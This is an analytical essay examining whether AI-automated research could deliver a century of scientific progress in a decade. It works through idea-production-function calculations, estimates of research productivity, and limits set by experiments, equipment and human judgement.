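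If a researcher works 2,000 hours a year, 300 billion hours is 150 million researcher-years. By that measure, AlphaFold did as much work in one year as all the world's researchers, in every field, would do in 15, and AI would have passed parity many times over. But biology advanced by far less than 15 years of the whole world's research. Amodei counts perhaps one major new tool or technique a year in biology, so AlphaFold would be about one year's worth of progress in the field.

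Most of those 150 million researcher-years represent work that nobody would have chosen to do. Determining a protein's structure by experiment is slow and expensive, so biologists used to pick the proteins they most needed to know about. AlphaFold predicted the structures of those proteins and of millions of others that few people will ever look up. Similarly, a spreadsheet does many sums that no firm would have hired clerks to do.

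AlphaFold also sped up only one step in a long process. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it does not explain why a protein folds as it does, and that experiments still give more detail about properties that matter for drugs. Researchers must then find a molecule that acts on the protein and test it in cells, animals and people. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AlphaFold's biggest contributions are probably still to come. That may well be true, but it would be odd to count those contributions now.

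The work that AI replaces is therefore a poor measure of the progress it makes. A better measure is the number of extra scientists, free to choose their own problems, who would have advanced biology as much as AlphaFold did. That number must be far below 150 million, though no one knows how far. MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition of parity is similar. A general AI researcher would come closer to meeting it than AlphaFold does, because it could decide which structures were worth having and then move on to the next step. But estimates based on tokens or hours can't show whether it would choose well.

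### Objections to the count

AI systems are much better at some parts of research than others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called their abilities "jagged" in the second *International AI Safety Report*: leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in long tasks. AI has improved since that report came out in February 2026, but its abilities are still uneven. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee (Epoch AI, *Publications*).

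One reply is that people can do the parts that AI does badly until AI learns to do them. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which growth becomes explosive despite such gaps if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware. But they admit that no one has good data on which tasks will stay hard for AI or how much those tasks will slow the rest. Until AI can do those parts well, a count of millions of AI researchers will overstate what they can do.

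Adding up researchers is also misleading when quality matters more than numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed positions and voted on moves, with four world-class players suggesting options. They use the game to argue that smarter AI would be worth more than extra copies, and that the growth rate they use is therefore too low. But the game equally suggests that a very large number of mediocre AI researchers might never match one excellent scientist.

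Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers, though they concede that "there is room for disagreement here". If a million copies judge whether a line of research is promising, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.1, their average answer is no more reliable than that of ten independent experts of the same ability. The loss is much smaller when the copies work on separate problems, and experiments or formal proofs can expose a shared error. Laboratories could also combine models from different companies. Shared errors are most dangerous in choosing what to study, because adding copies does not help find an idea that every copy overlooks.

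The calculation also assumes that research keeps a constant share of the computing power used to run AI. Most AI computing power is outside the leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI, and scientists will have to compete for it with customers who want computer code or customer service. Epoch AI also warns that demand from agents may soon exceed supply and push up the price of the best models. A small share would delay parity only modestly, as long as it doesn't keep shrinking. If research got a tenth of the computing power that MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose, parity would come about nine months later if AI effort grew 25-fold a year, or 17 months later if it grew 5-fold. Research's share may even be rising within AI companies. Epoch AI found that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

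A more serious doubt is whether AI will reach parity at all, since the post-parity growth rates don't measure how likely that is. A single missing skill could delay parity indefinitely, while an error about computing power would delay it by months. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their expectation of parity on rising benchmark scores and on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Chan and colleagues extend the second trend and find that AI could complete AI research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, though they call such extrapolations tentative. In October 2026, Epoch answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research. If AI's abilities levelled off short of what independent research requires, companies could still run 25 times as many copies each year, but those copies would only be assistants, and the pace of research would still depend on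 human researchers.

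## From more research effort to faster progress

Suppose AI reaches parity and its research effort keeps growing. How much faster technology then advances depends on how much progress the extra effort buys, and on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. Economists combine the two in an *idea production function*, an equation that gives the rate of progress from the amount of research effort and the level of technology already reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this one:

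(dA/dt)/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, as measured by TFP, so the left-hand side is the growth rate of TFP. S is research effort (S for scientists), and α is a constant that fixes the units. The equation has the same form as the one for AI software in the feedback loop, but here A covers technology as a whole.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for *stepping on toes*, the loss from duplication when more researchers work at the same time. If λ were 1, there would be no loss, and doubling effort would double the rate of progress. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of 0.75, a hundredfold increase in effort makes progress only about 30 times as fast.

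The exponent β (beta) measures *fishing out*, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 2.4. At that value, once technology has doubled, the same research effort produces less than a fifth of the earlier growth rate, and restoring that rate takes about nine times as many researchers.

Because of fishing out, a one-off increase in effort can't speed up progress permanently. Suppose the number of researchers rose tenfold and then went back to growing at its usual rate. Technology would advance 5.6 times as fast at first, but researchers would soon reach the harder ideas, and progress would slow to its usual rate. Technology would eventually be about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Parity alone only doubles research effort, which by the same equation would eventually leave technology about a quarter more advanced.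 The argument for a century in a decade therefore depends on AI research effort growing fast for years after parity.

### Where the values come from

The value of β goes back to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which tested the assumption, common in economic models, that a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. It defined *research productivity* as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If the assumption were right, this ratio would stay the same.

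For the American economy, they used TFP growth in each decade as the output of research. They measured the input by dividing spending on research, software and other intellectual property by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 per cent a year, while TFP growth has fallen somewhat. Research productivity has therefore dropped by a factor of 41. By these figures, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

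When growth is steady, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of technology. With a fall of about 5 per cent and growth of about 1.5 per cent, β is above 3. Bloom and colleagues give 3.4, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give 3.1, citing the later published version of Bloom's paper. Both figures assume that λ is 1. If λ is lower, crowding explains part of the fall in research productivity and fishing out explains less of it, so MacAskill and Moorhouse use a β of 2.4 with a λ of 0.75.

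There is much less evidence for the λ of 0.75. Bloom and colleagues assume it in an appendix to check that their conclusion still holds if researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and they write that there is "no consensus" on the right value. They mention one economist who considered a λ above 1, on the grounds that researchers help one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

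Research productivity has also fallen in most of the narrower fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. Their figures assume a λ of 1, and the ranges come from different ways of counting research.

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity a year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips (transistors per chip) | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Maize yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
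| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | 2.5 to −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | Not estimated |
| Sales of listed companies | Three decades from the 1980s | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has kept doubling about every two years, but keeping up that pace now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in 1971. Chips still have the lowest β in the table, apart from one of the measures for cotton, because each increase in chip density has made the next one only slightly harder. Research productivity in chips has fallen quickly because chip companies expanded their research so quickly.

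The decline has exceptions. One measure of research productivity rose for cotton, and productivity in two categories of cancer research improved substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. About 12 per cent of the 469 companies that Bloom and colleagues followed over three decades got better at turning research into sales growth.

Research productivity has fallen 41-fold in the economy as a whole, a figure that includes new fields. This is evidence against the idea that researchers make up for the decline in each field by opening new ones, as they did when they moved from steam to electricity to semiconductors. If they did make up for it, productivity would fall in each field but hold steady across the economy.

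These figures establish that growth per researcher has fallen, but fishing out is only one explanation. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares research to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating any faster. Diminishing returns could be the cause, but so could a fault in the car. Bloom and colleagues mention two possible faults. Established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their markets, and the country may be spending too little on basic science. If much of the extra effort went into defending markets, a β of 2.4 overstates how quickly ideas have been getting harder to find. AI researchers would then do better than the model predicts, unless companies also put them to work defending markets.

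Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. The choice of benchmark matters less here than it might seem, because in this equation even steps of a constant absolute size get harder whenever β is above 1, as it is for the economy as a whole. But in chips, where β is 0.2, steps of a constant size have become easier, and only constant percentage growth has become harder.

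### Fitting a century into ten years

With these values, the calculation behind a century in a decade is short. TFP grows at a steady rate when the gain from additional researchers exactly cancels the rising difficulty of ideas. That happens when

growth of A = λ × growth of S / β = 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

which is the baseline rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition of a century of progress. To go ten times faster, TFP has to grow by 12.5 per cent a year. Research effort must first jump far enough to make S^0.75 ten times larger, which takes a 21.5-fold increase (10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5). It must then grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, because researchers now reach the harder ideas ten times sooner. Over the decade, this comes to

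21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 21.5 × 28.9 ≈ 620

The formula printed in MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote contains an error. It compounds the growth rate of technology over the ten years instead of the growth rate of research effort, which would give about 70. Their stated result of 620 comes from the correct formula.

Even so, 620 is somewhat too low. Effort grows 29-fold in ten years at 40 per cent a year, but 50-fold in a hundred years at 4 per cent. To reproduce the full century of progress, effort has to grow 50-fold within the ten years on top of the initial jump, for a total increase of about 1,090-fold. The 620-fold increase produces about 90 years of progress.

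The 21-fold jump on the first day is a simplifying assumption. If effort instead grows from parity at a constant rate, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it must roughly double every year, or grow about 1,000-fold over the decade. Solving the equation in continuous time gives a higher answer, about 120 per cent a year and 2,600-fold in total, because rapid growth late in the decade has to make up for the slow early years.

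These numbers are tiny compared with the growth MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from AI. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows 5-fold a year and ends the decade about ten million times higher. They calculate that TFP would then be about 50 times its starting level, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the baseline rate. Calculating in one-year steps reproduces their figure, but those steps are too coarse because effort quintuples within each one. If effort rises continuously instead, TFP increases 33-fold, equivalent to about 280 years of progress.

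That is still nearly three centuries in a decade, but a small return on ten million times the effort. The aggressive scenario multiplies effort by roughly another ten million and yields about 670 years. Fishing out is so strong in this model that even very large errors in the count of AI researchers change the result only modestly. If AI research effort grew by a factor of 10,000 instead of ten million, the model would still give more than a century.

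### How much depends on lambda

We can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from a century of steady growth. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and TFP by 1.25 per cent, the ratio must be about 0.31, but a λ of 1 with a β of 3.2 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.6 fit that history equally well. The first pair implies that researchers hardly get in one another's way but ideas quickly get harder to find, while the second implies a lot of crowding and ideas that get harder to find more slowly. The predicted effects of a sudden surge in effort are very different for the two pairs, because crowding sets in immediately, whereas ideas get harder to find only as technology advances.

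In the table, β varies with λ to keep the baseline at 1.25 per cent. The third column uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's method, a jump followed by ten years of 40 per cent growth. The fourth assumes constant growth from parity, with no jump.

| λ | β | Effort needed for a century in a decade, with a jump | The same, with constant growth | Progress in the conservative scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
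| 1 | 3.2 | 290-fold | 850-fold | 320 years |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 620-fold | 2,600-fold | 280 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2,900-fold | 25,000-fold | 220 years |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 290,000-fold | 30 million-fold | 90 years |

The conservative scenario falls short of a century only if λ is below about 0.27, which would mean that doubling the world's research effort made progress only about a fifth faster. Economists normally use far higher values. So if the equation has the right form, uncertainty about λ alone doesn't threaten the conclusion.

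Some evidence suggests that λ would be higher for AI than for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect comes from a decline in average talent. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so the profession takes in less suitable people as it grows. The millionth copy of an AI model is as able as the first, so this part of the loss would disappear and λ would be closer to 1.

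The data may already correct for talent, however. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by a standard wage. Less talented researchers generally earn less, so they already count for less in that measure, which is one of the main reasons they give for setting λ at 1. Lowering λ to 0.75 and then raising it again for talent could therefore count differences in talent twice. In any case, the table shows that moving from 0.75 to 1 would only cut the required effort by a half to two-thirds. The tendency of identical copies to make the same mistakes could lower λ, but nobody has measured how strong that effect is in research.

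The speed of the increase could matter more. Bloom and colleagues suggest that λ may be lower in the short run than in the long run. If a country doubled its research in a single year, many of the new researchers would duplicate existing work, but if it expanded gradually, they would have time to move into different problems. Human research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, and in the conservative scenario AI would make total effort grow by about 400 per cent. The short-run value is therefore the relevant one, and the historical data contain little information about it. AI researchers might divide up their work much faster than people do, since a central system could assign the problems, which is plausible but is a guess about how AI laboratories will be organised.

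### Beyond the range of the data

A deeper objection is that an equation fitted to slow growth in human researchers may not hold for the much faster growth that AI would bring. The American data cover a 23-fold increase in research effort over several decades, while the conservative scenario adds a ten-million-fold increase in one decade. The increase in the data also never produced a lasting acceleration, and TFP growth drifted down. In the model, this is because fishing out cancelled the benefit of the additional researchers, and growth would have been even slower without them. That interpretation is reasonable, but it means that the central prediction, a surge in progress after a surge in effort, rests on a λ that MacAskill and Moorhouse took from a robustness check.

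Genewein and colleagues also note that in forecasts of AI itself, small errors in an exponential growth rate quickly become large errors in the prediction, and the median forecast may not be much use for making decisions. They add that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, in which frictions slow growth well before it becomes explosive, and that no one knows at what point those frictions begin for automated AI research.

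Other equations can fit the past equally well but give very different predictions for the future. A logarithmic equation, for instance, can give the same effect as MacAskill and Moorhouse's for a few more researchers today, but a far smaller speed-up for ten million times as many. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, note that it is trivial to produce explosive growth in models where researchers search through combinations of existing ideas, but that in practice countries have struggled to raise their long-run growth even slightly. They therefore restrict their own model to changes in a steady growth rate, and would call a doubling of growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year transformational.

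MacAskill and Moorhouse's main defence against such worries is that the conservative scenario supplies thousands of times more effort than the equation requires. This margin does not help if additional effort stops being useful at some point, so it matters how far the equation holds. If effort above 400 times the level at parity added nothing, the conservative scenario would still produce about a century of progress, because useful effort would reach that limit in under four years and stay there for the other six. If the limit were 100 times, the scenario would produce about 70 years of progress.

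A cautious reader might trust the equation only for one more 23-fold increase, the size of the increase in the data. AI would reach that limit in about two years, and the decade would bring roughly 45 years of progress, or about 30 with a λ of 0.5 instead of 0.75. So the ten million-fold figure matters far less to the argument than it seems to. Most of the disagreement should be about the first few-hundred-fold increase in research effort, especially whether a 23-fold increase within two years would have anything like the effect of one over several decades.

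The measure of effort is another reason for caution. Bloom and colleagues' S covers everything that research budgets pay for, including laboratory equipment and materials, converted into a number of researchers at the going wage. MacAskill and Moorhouse's basic calculation replaces S with AI thinking alone. This works only if equipment and materials grow along with AI thinking or if it can substitute for them. Adding physical inputs to the equation raises the amount of AI effort required.

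### Doubts about the next ten years

Some economists doubt that AI will have large effects on science in the near future, whatever the equation implies. Agrawal and colleagues quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.55 per cent in total over the following ten years. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition, TFP rises by about 250 per cent in the accelerated decade.

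The two figures conflict less than they appear to. Acemoglu's estimate covers AI taking over tasks in the production of goods and services. He leaves out the possibility that AI could transform the process of science, because advances on that scale do not seem likely to him within ten years. His ten years begin in 2024, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse's begin soon after parity, so the two figures could both be right if parity came in, say, 2040.

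Acemoglu's reason for leaving science out has become harder to defend since he wrote. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results from 2026 in which AI did much of the work, including hundreds of manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. These results show that AI can already produce research in at least one field, but not that it will raise TFP.

Agrawal and colleagues contrast Acemoglu with Charles Jones, who helped estimate β. Jones has considered, as a thought experiment rather than a forecast, what would happen if AI substituted for people in innovation and growth rose to perhaps 10 per cent a year. In more recent work, he expects a much more gradual acceleration, because the tasks that improve most slowly hold back the rest.

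Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain essential in parts of science for at least the next ten years or so, especially where data are sparse. Their model therefore treats AI as making human scientists more productive, not as adding to their number. If they are right, the large increases in S that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would not begin in that period, and progress would still depend on how many people can exercise that judgement.

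## When experiments and equipment limit the speed-up

An extra researcher, human or artificial, adds little to a laboratory that has run out of equipment. Economists call the additional output from one more unit of an input its *marginal return*. Amodei gives the example of an air force that is short of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. He thinks people should talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon.

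He lists five factors that can hold research back even when intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and long-term studies of people can take decades. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics. Some systems are too complex to predict, and in a chaotic one, such as three bodies orbiting each other, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers. People add limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, physical laws set some absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

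Several of these limits apply at once in biology. Amodei once collected large amounts of data on the proteins in cells. The data were noisy, and he often couldn't tell from them which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell. Greater intelligence can extract more from such data, but not information that was never measured. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, but his list doesn't include an estimate of how much they would slow research until then. Economists have models for estimating this, and the results depend mainly on how well thinking can replace everything else research requires.

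### If thinking can replace equipment

MacAskill and Moorhouse add physical inputs to their equation in a footnote. They replace research effort, S, with

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. Economists call this a *Cobb-Douglas* function. The 0.7 comes from American data in which labour accounts for about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. With this function, ten times more thinking always makes S five times larger (10^0.7 ≈ 5), whether laboratories have plenty of equipment or are desperately short of it. Enough thinking can therefore make up for any shortage.

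Suppose equipment doesn't grow at all. Thinking then has to increase 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, or about 3.7 times as much, to make progress ten times faster at the start of the decade. After that, it has to grow by 57 per cent a year instead of 40. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow a round factor of ten for these effects, which raises the increase they require over the decade from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. This is too low, because the equation requires an increase of nearly 80,000-fold if thinking grows at a constant rate from parity, or roughly a tripling every year. But in their conservative scenario AI research effort grows fivefold every year, so the decade would still produce about 170 years of progress, down from 280 when the equation leaves out physical inputs.

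The weak point is the 0.7 used for thinking's share, because it covers all research labour, including technicians who look after mice and scientists who build their own apparatus. If physical work that AI could not do made up 30 per cent of that labour, thinking's share would be 0.49. If the share were below about that level and equipment stayed fixed, the conservative scenario would fall short of a century of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that thinking and labour are not the same, but reply that AI could also take over some of the work that laboratories now pay for in other ways. That is possible, and laboratories would surely buy some more equipment over ten years. Still, the margin is much smaller than one would expect from ten-million-fold growth in AI effort.

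Trammell's equation describes a workforce that runs out of tasks to do in parallel. It is less favourable because progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times more effort would raise TFP growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, a 13-fold increase. The calculation omits fishing out, the tendency for new ideas to become harder to find, which would reduce the increase.

### If some tasks stay slow

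In both of those equations, more thinking always brings more progress. Other economists think progress would reach a ceiling. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* takes this argument from Aghion, Jones and Jones and illustrates it with a research project that has two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI summarises the papers instantly, someone still has to do the pipetting before anyone can write the next paper.

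In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) turned this idea into a model for calculating the maximum speed-up. He also co-wrote Aghion, Jones and Jones with Charles Jones, who helped estimate β. His model divides research into tasks that either people or machines can do, where "machines" include microscopes as well as AI. It then averages the output of all the tasks, and the type of average depends on a number called θ (theta).

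When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and doing well at one task can make up for doing badly at another. When θ is 0, it is the geometric mean, or Cobb-Douglas. Below 0, the tasks that go worst matter most. Jones gives the example of two equally important inputs that both start at 1. If one grows without limit while the other stays at 1, the geometric mean also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean, where θ is −1, never gets above 2.

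A laboratory in the model has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. With b standing for θ/(θ − 1), the rate of progress is

growth of Z = ζ × Z^(φ−1) × D / [g × (μ/M)^b + (1 − g) × (w/H)^b]^(1/b)

Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as TFP or survival from a disease, and D is the budget. Machines do a share g of the tasks. A unit of machine work costs μ/M, and a unit of human work costs w/H. The terms ζ and Z^(φ−1) don't change at the moment AI arrives.

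To find the most that AI could add, suppose it becomes infinitely productive at its share of the tasks. Its cost, μ/M, falls to zero, and the first term in the brackets disappears. Dividing the result by the rate of progress when people do everything (g = 0) leaves

greatest speed-up = (1 − g)^−(1 − 1/θ)

When θ is −1, the speed-up is 1/(1 − g)². If AI does half the tasks, research can go at most four times as fast. The laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half and get twice as much of that work done, and unlimited output from the AI's half doubles progress again. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do about 68 per cent of the tasks.

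In the strictest case, where θ is minus infinity, every task has to keep pace with the others and the formula becomes 1/(1 − g). This is *Amdahl's law*, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. A tenfold speed-up then requires AI to do 90 per cent of the tasks. Jones associates Amdahl's law with a θ of −1, which is right if the resources for each task are fixed. In his model the laboratory can move money between tasks, so the law applies only when θ is minus infinity.

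A tenfold speed-up at the start also would not last, because of fishing out. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, a one-off boost that made research ten times more productive would produce about 50 years of progress in the decade, if human research effort otherwise kept growing as usual. A full century of progress would require a boost of about 54-fold. The last column of the table shows how much of research AI would have to do to make a boost that large possible.

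| θ | Greatest speed-up if AI does half the tasks | If AI does 90% | Share needed for a tenfold speed-up | Share needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | No limit | No limit | Any, with enough AI | Any, with enough AI |
| −0.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 54% | 74% |
| −1 | 4 times | 100 times | 68% | 86% |
| −2 | 2.8 times | 32 times | 78% | 93% |
| Minus infinity (Amdahl's law) | 2 times | 10 times | 90% | 98% |

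The choice of θ therefore matters more than almost any assumption in the count of AI researchers. Suppose AI did 70 per cent of research, the share that MacAskill and Moorhouse give to thinking, and did it infinitely well. Progress would be at most 11 times faster with a θ of −1, and 3.3 times faster under Amdahl's law. After fishing out, the decade would bring about 53 years of progress with a θ of −1 and 26 under Amdahl's law. Cobb-Douglas gives 170 years with the same share, even with only the conservative growth in AI.

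Jones starts from today's laboratories instead of all-human research, and assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs already account for a third of spending. With a θ of −1, making all of these inputs infinitely productive would speed up progress only 2.25 times. If AI could do only half of what they do, because it can't replace a telescope or a building, the figure falls to 1.44. Taking over human tasks makes much more difference. If all the non-labour inputs were infinitely productive and AI also did a quarter of human research tasks infinitely well, progress could be four times faster. If it did 90 per cent of those tasks, progress could be 225 times faster.

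By his estimate, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of the tasks people do now. That agrees with the 68 per cent above, because people account for two-thirds of spending today, and once AI has taken over just over half of their work, about 32 per cent of all research is left with people. AI would also have to do its share well, though how many tasks it can do matters more than how well it does them. If it took over 60 per cent of human tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times more productive on average to reach a tenfold speed-up, but if it took over 80 per cent, ten times would be enough.

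### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The best evidence for a θ of about −1 comes from a study that Jones published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found it was below 0 in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they looked at how results varied with the people on a team, not the quality of its machines, and a weak member may hold back a team more or less than a slow experiment holds back an AI.

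Jones also points out that parts of research have already become enormously faster. His computer takes a minute to do a calculation for a large statistical analysis that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This counts against Cobb-Douglas only if calculation used to be a large part of economists' work. Even under Cobb-Douglas, if a task accounted for 5 per cent of research, making it a million times more productive would only double the rate of progress.

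Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. They write that better teaching materials can improve education only to a limited extent while pupils still need teachers and classrooms. In their model, the benefits of more AI level off as long as thinking and physical work complement each other. Their figure for how easily one can replace the other comes from estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to a biology laboratory. They note that the benefits need not level off if technology gradually turns physical tasks into ones a computer can do.

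The values of θ and g probably vary across science. Jones contrasts software design, where thinking makes up nearly all the tasks, with the development of a cancer drug, where experiments make up a large share. He offers both as illustrations and doesn't estimate either.

He does suggest how researchers could measure g. PaperBench, a test of whether AI can replicate machine-learning papers, breaks 20 papers into 8,316 small tasks. The best system he cites completed 21 per cent of them. With a θ of −1, that would limit the speed-up to 1.6 times. The score is from 2025, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of current AI. Replicating a paper also doesn't involve choosing what to study.

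Jones expects "double bottlenecks" even if research sped up. The slowest tasks limit progress within each field, and because of Baumol's cost disease, the slowest fields limit the gain to the whole economy. Similarly, a cure for cancer would extend life by less than people might hope if heart disease and dementia stayed as common as they are now.

A much smaller speed-up would still matter. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual TFP growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, living standards would rise about 50-fold over 150 years.

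### The novelty bottleneck

Human judgement could also limit research, even where no laboratory is involved. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a long series of decisions, some of which are "novel", meaning that the AI can't predict what the person directing it would want. A person has to make those decisions and check the results, so a task twice as long takes twice as much human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but the total still grows with the length of the task until the AI needs no human input.

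Liang uses Amdahl's law to explain why Amodei expects a century of biology to take five to ten years rather than five to ten months. If about 90 per cent of scientific work is routine and the other 10 per cent is insights that have to come one after another, speeding up the routine part can make science at most ten times faster.

Liang assumes that split and doesn't measure it. An 80/20 split would give a fivefold speed-up and a 95/5 split would give a 20-fold one. Both are within the range that Amodei's forecast implies, so the match with his figure is weak support for the model.

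Amodei also gets his figure in a different way. He expects AI to have the insights itself, and thinks that running experiments and building equipment would stop progress from going 100 times faster. Liang leaves such physical delays out of the model. Liang also concedes that an AI that thought 100 times faster than a person could work through a year's worth of successive insights in a few days. In that case the 10 per cent would speed up as well, and the tenfold limit would disappear. The novelty bottleneck is a good reason to expect slow progress while people still have to supply the judgement, but the claim of a century in a decade is about what happens when AI can supply it.

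### Ways around the limit

In most of their replies to the objection about experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse in effect argue that AI could take over more of research than it seems, or that the remaining research could expand.

AI could design better experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if equipment were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. According to Amodei, many of biology's most important tools came from small projects that people had not thought promising. This suggests that ingenuity can sometimes replace expensive equipment, though his examples are all successes. Better design can reduce the number of experiments a laboratory has to run, but it doesn't shorten the time cells take to grow.

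AI could also learn more from data that scientists already have. The best evidence is AlphaFold, which learned to predict protein structures from ones that biologists had already worked out. The turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, estimates that those data took about 100,000 PhD-years to produce. AlphaFold made that work far more useful, but it could not have succeeded without those experiments. Few fields have such a large, clean collection of data on the right question. In the others, scientists have to collect the data first, and they can do so only as fast as the experiments allow.

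MacAskill and Moorhouse think simulations could often replace experiments in some fields, including materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. AI has become very good at short-term weather forecasting, but Duraisamy notes that this depended on more than 50 years of work on simulators and on ways of combining them with sensor measurements. A simulation of a poorly understood disease would have no such foundation. Researchers would have to check its predictions against real patients or animals, which could take as long as the experiments the simulation was supposed to replace.

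A simpler answer is to build more laboratories. If AI made research labour almost free, a laboratory that now spends 30 per cent of its budget on equipment and materials could spend nearly all of it on them, and have about 3.3 times as much. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when AI does 70 per cent of research. Society could also spend more on research, which Jones estimates now takes about 3 per cent of the economy. A tenfold increase would take 30 per cent of everything the economy produces and, combined with the 3.3-fold gain, would give laboratories 33 times as much equipment as now. In the strictest case, a century of progress in a decade requires a 54-fold boost, so equipment would also have to become much cheaper or more productive.

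Robots could make experiments cheaper and take over the physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that, in the meantime, AI could direct people who move into laboratory work from other jobs. In 2025 they judged general-purpose robots to be about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, but improving rapidly. They calculate that if the cost of humanoid robots fell with production as fast as the cost of solar panels has, a robot would be 97.5 per cent cheaper once factories were making a billion a year.

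Some laboratories already use robots to carry out experiments and AI to analyse the results and choose the next experiment, without waiting for a person. These *self-driving laboratories* can save a lot of time if people are the slow part. But suppose that cells take five days to grow and people need another two to handle them and analyse the results. Perfect automation would cut the cycle from seven days to five, making it only 1.4 times faster. The laboratory could gain much more by running a thousand such experiments side by side, if they don't depend on one another.

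Reports that a robotic laboratory tested more samples are weak evidence that science would speed up. Stronger evidence would show that it took less time to get from a question to a reliable answer, including any steps that people still do. MacAskill and Moorhouse give no such measurements for robotic laboratories. Duraisamy expects these laboratories to shorten some timescales in drug and materials research but to leave other bottlenecks in place, and he gives no figures either. Without such measurements, the case that robotic laboratories could bring a century of progress in a decade rests mostly on what robots might be able to do later.

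### Growth from the rest of the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI's largest effects will come from outside research. They say that research and development has accounted for only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity, and that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. Besides reasoning, much of a researcher's work requires acting independently, dealing with images and other kinds of information, and keeping track of a long project. By the time AI can do all of that, they expect it to be able to do most other jobs too, which together are worth far more to the economy.

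This argument is about economic value, so it doesn't directly contradict the claim that research would speed up, but it does change the likely order of events. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI transforming research first and then helping to build the robots and factories of an industrial explosion. If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI would spread through factories, construction and transport at about the same time as it took over research. Laboratories and equipment could then become cheaper much sooner, and the physical limits on research would be weaker. But AI would first have to be able to do a wide range of work outside research, including physical work, and the accelerated decade might not begin until then.

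## Discoveries that must wait for earlier discoveries

More laboratories help only if there are experiments ready to run in them. Some experiments can't begin until an earlier one has produced a result, a material or an instrument they need.

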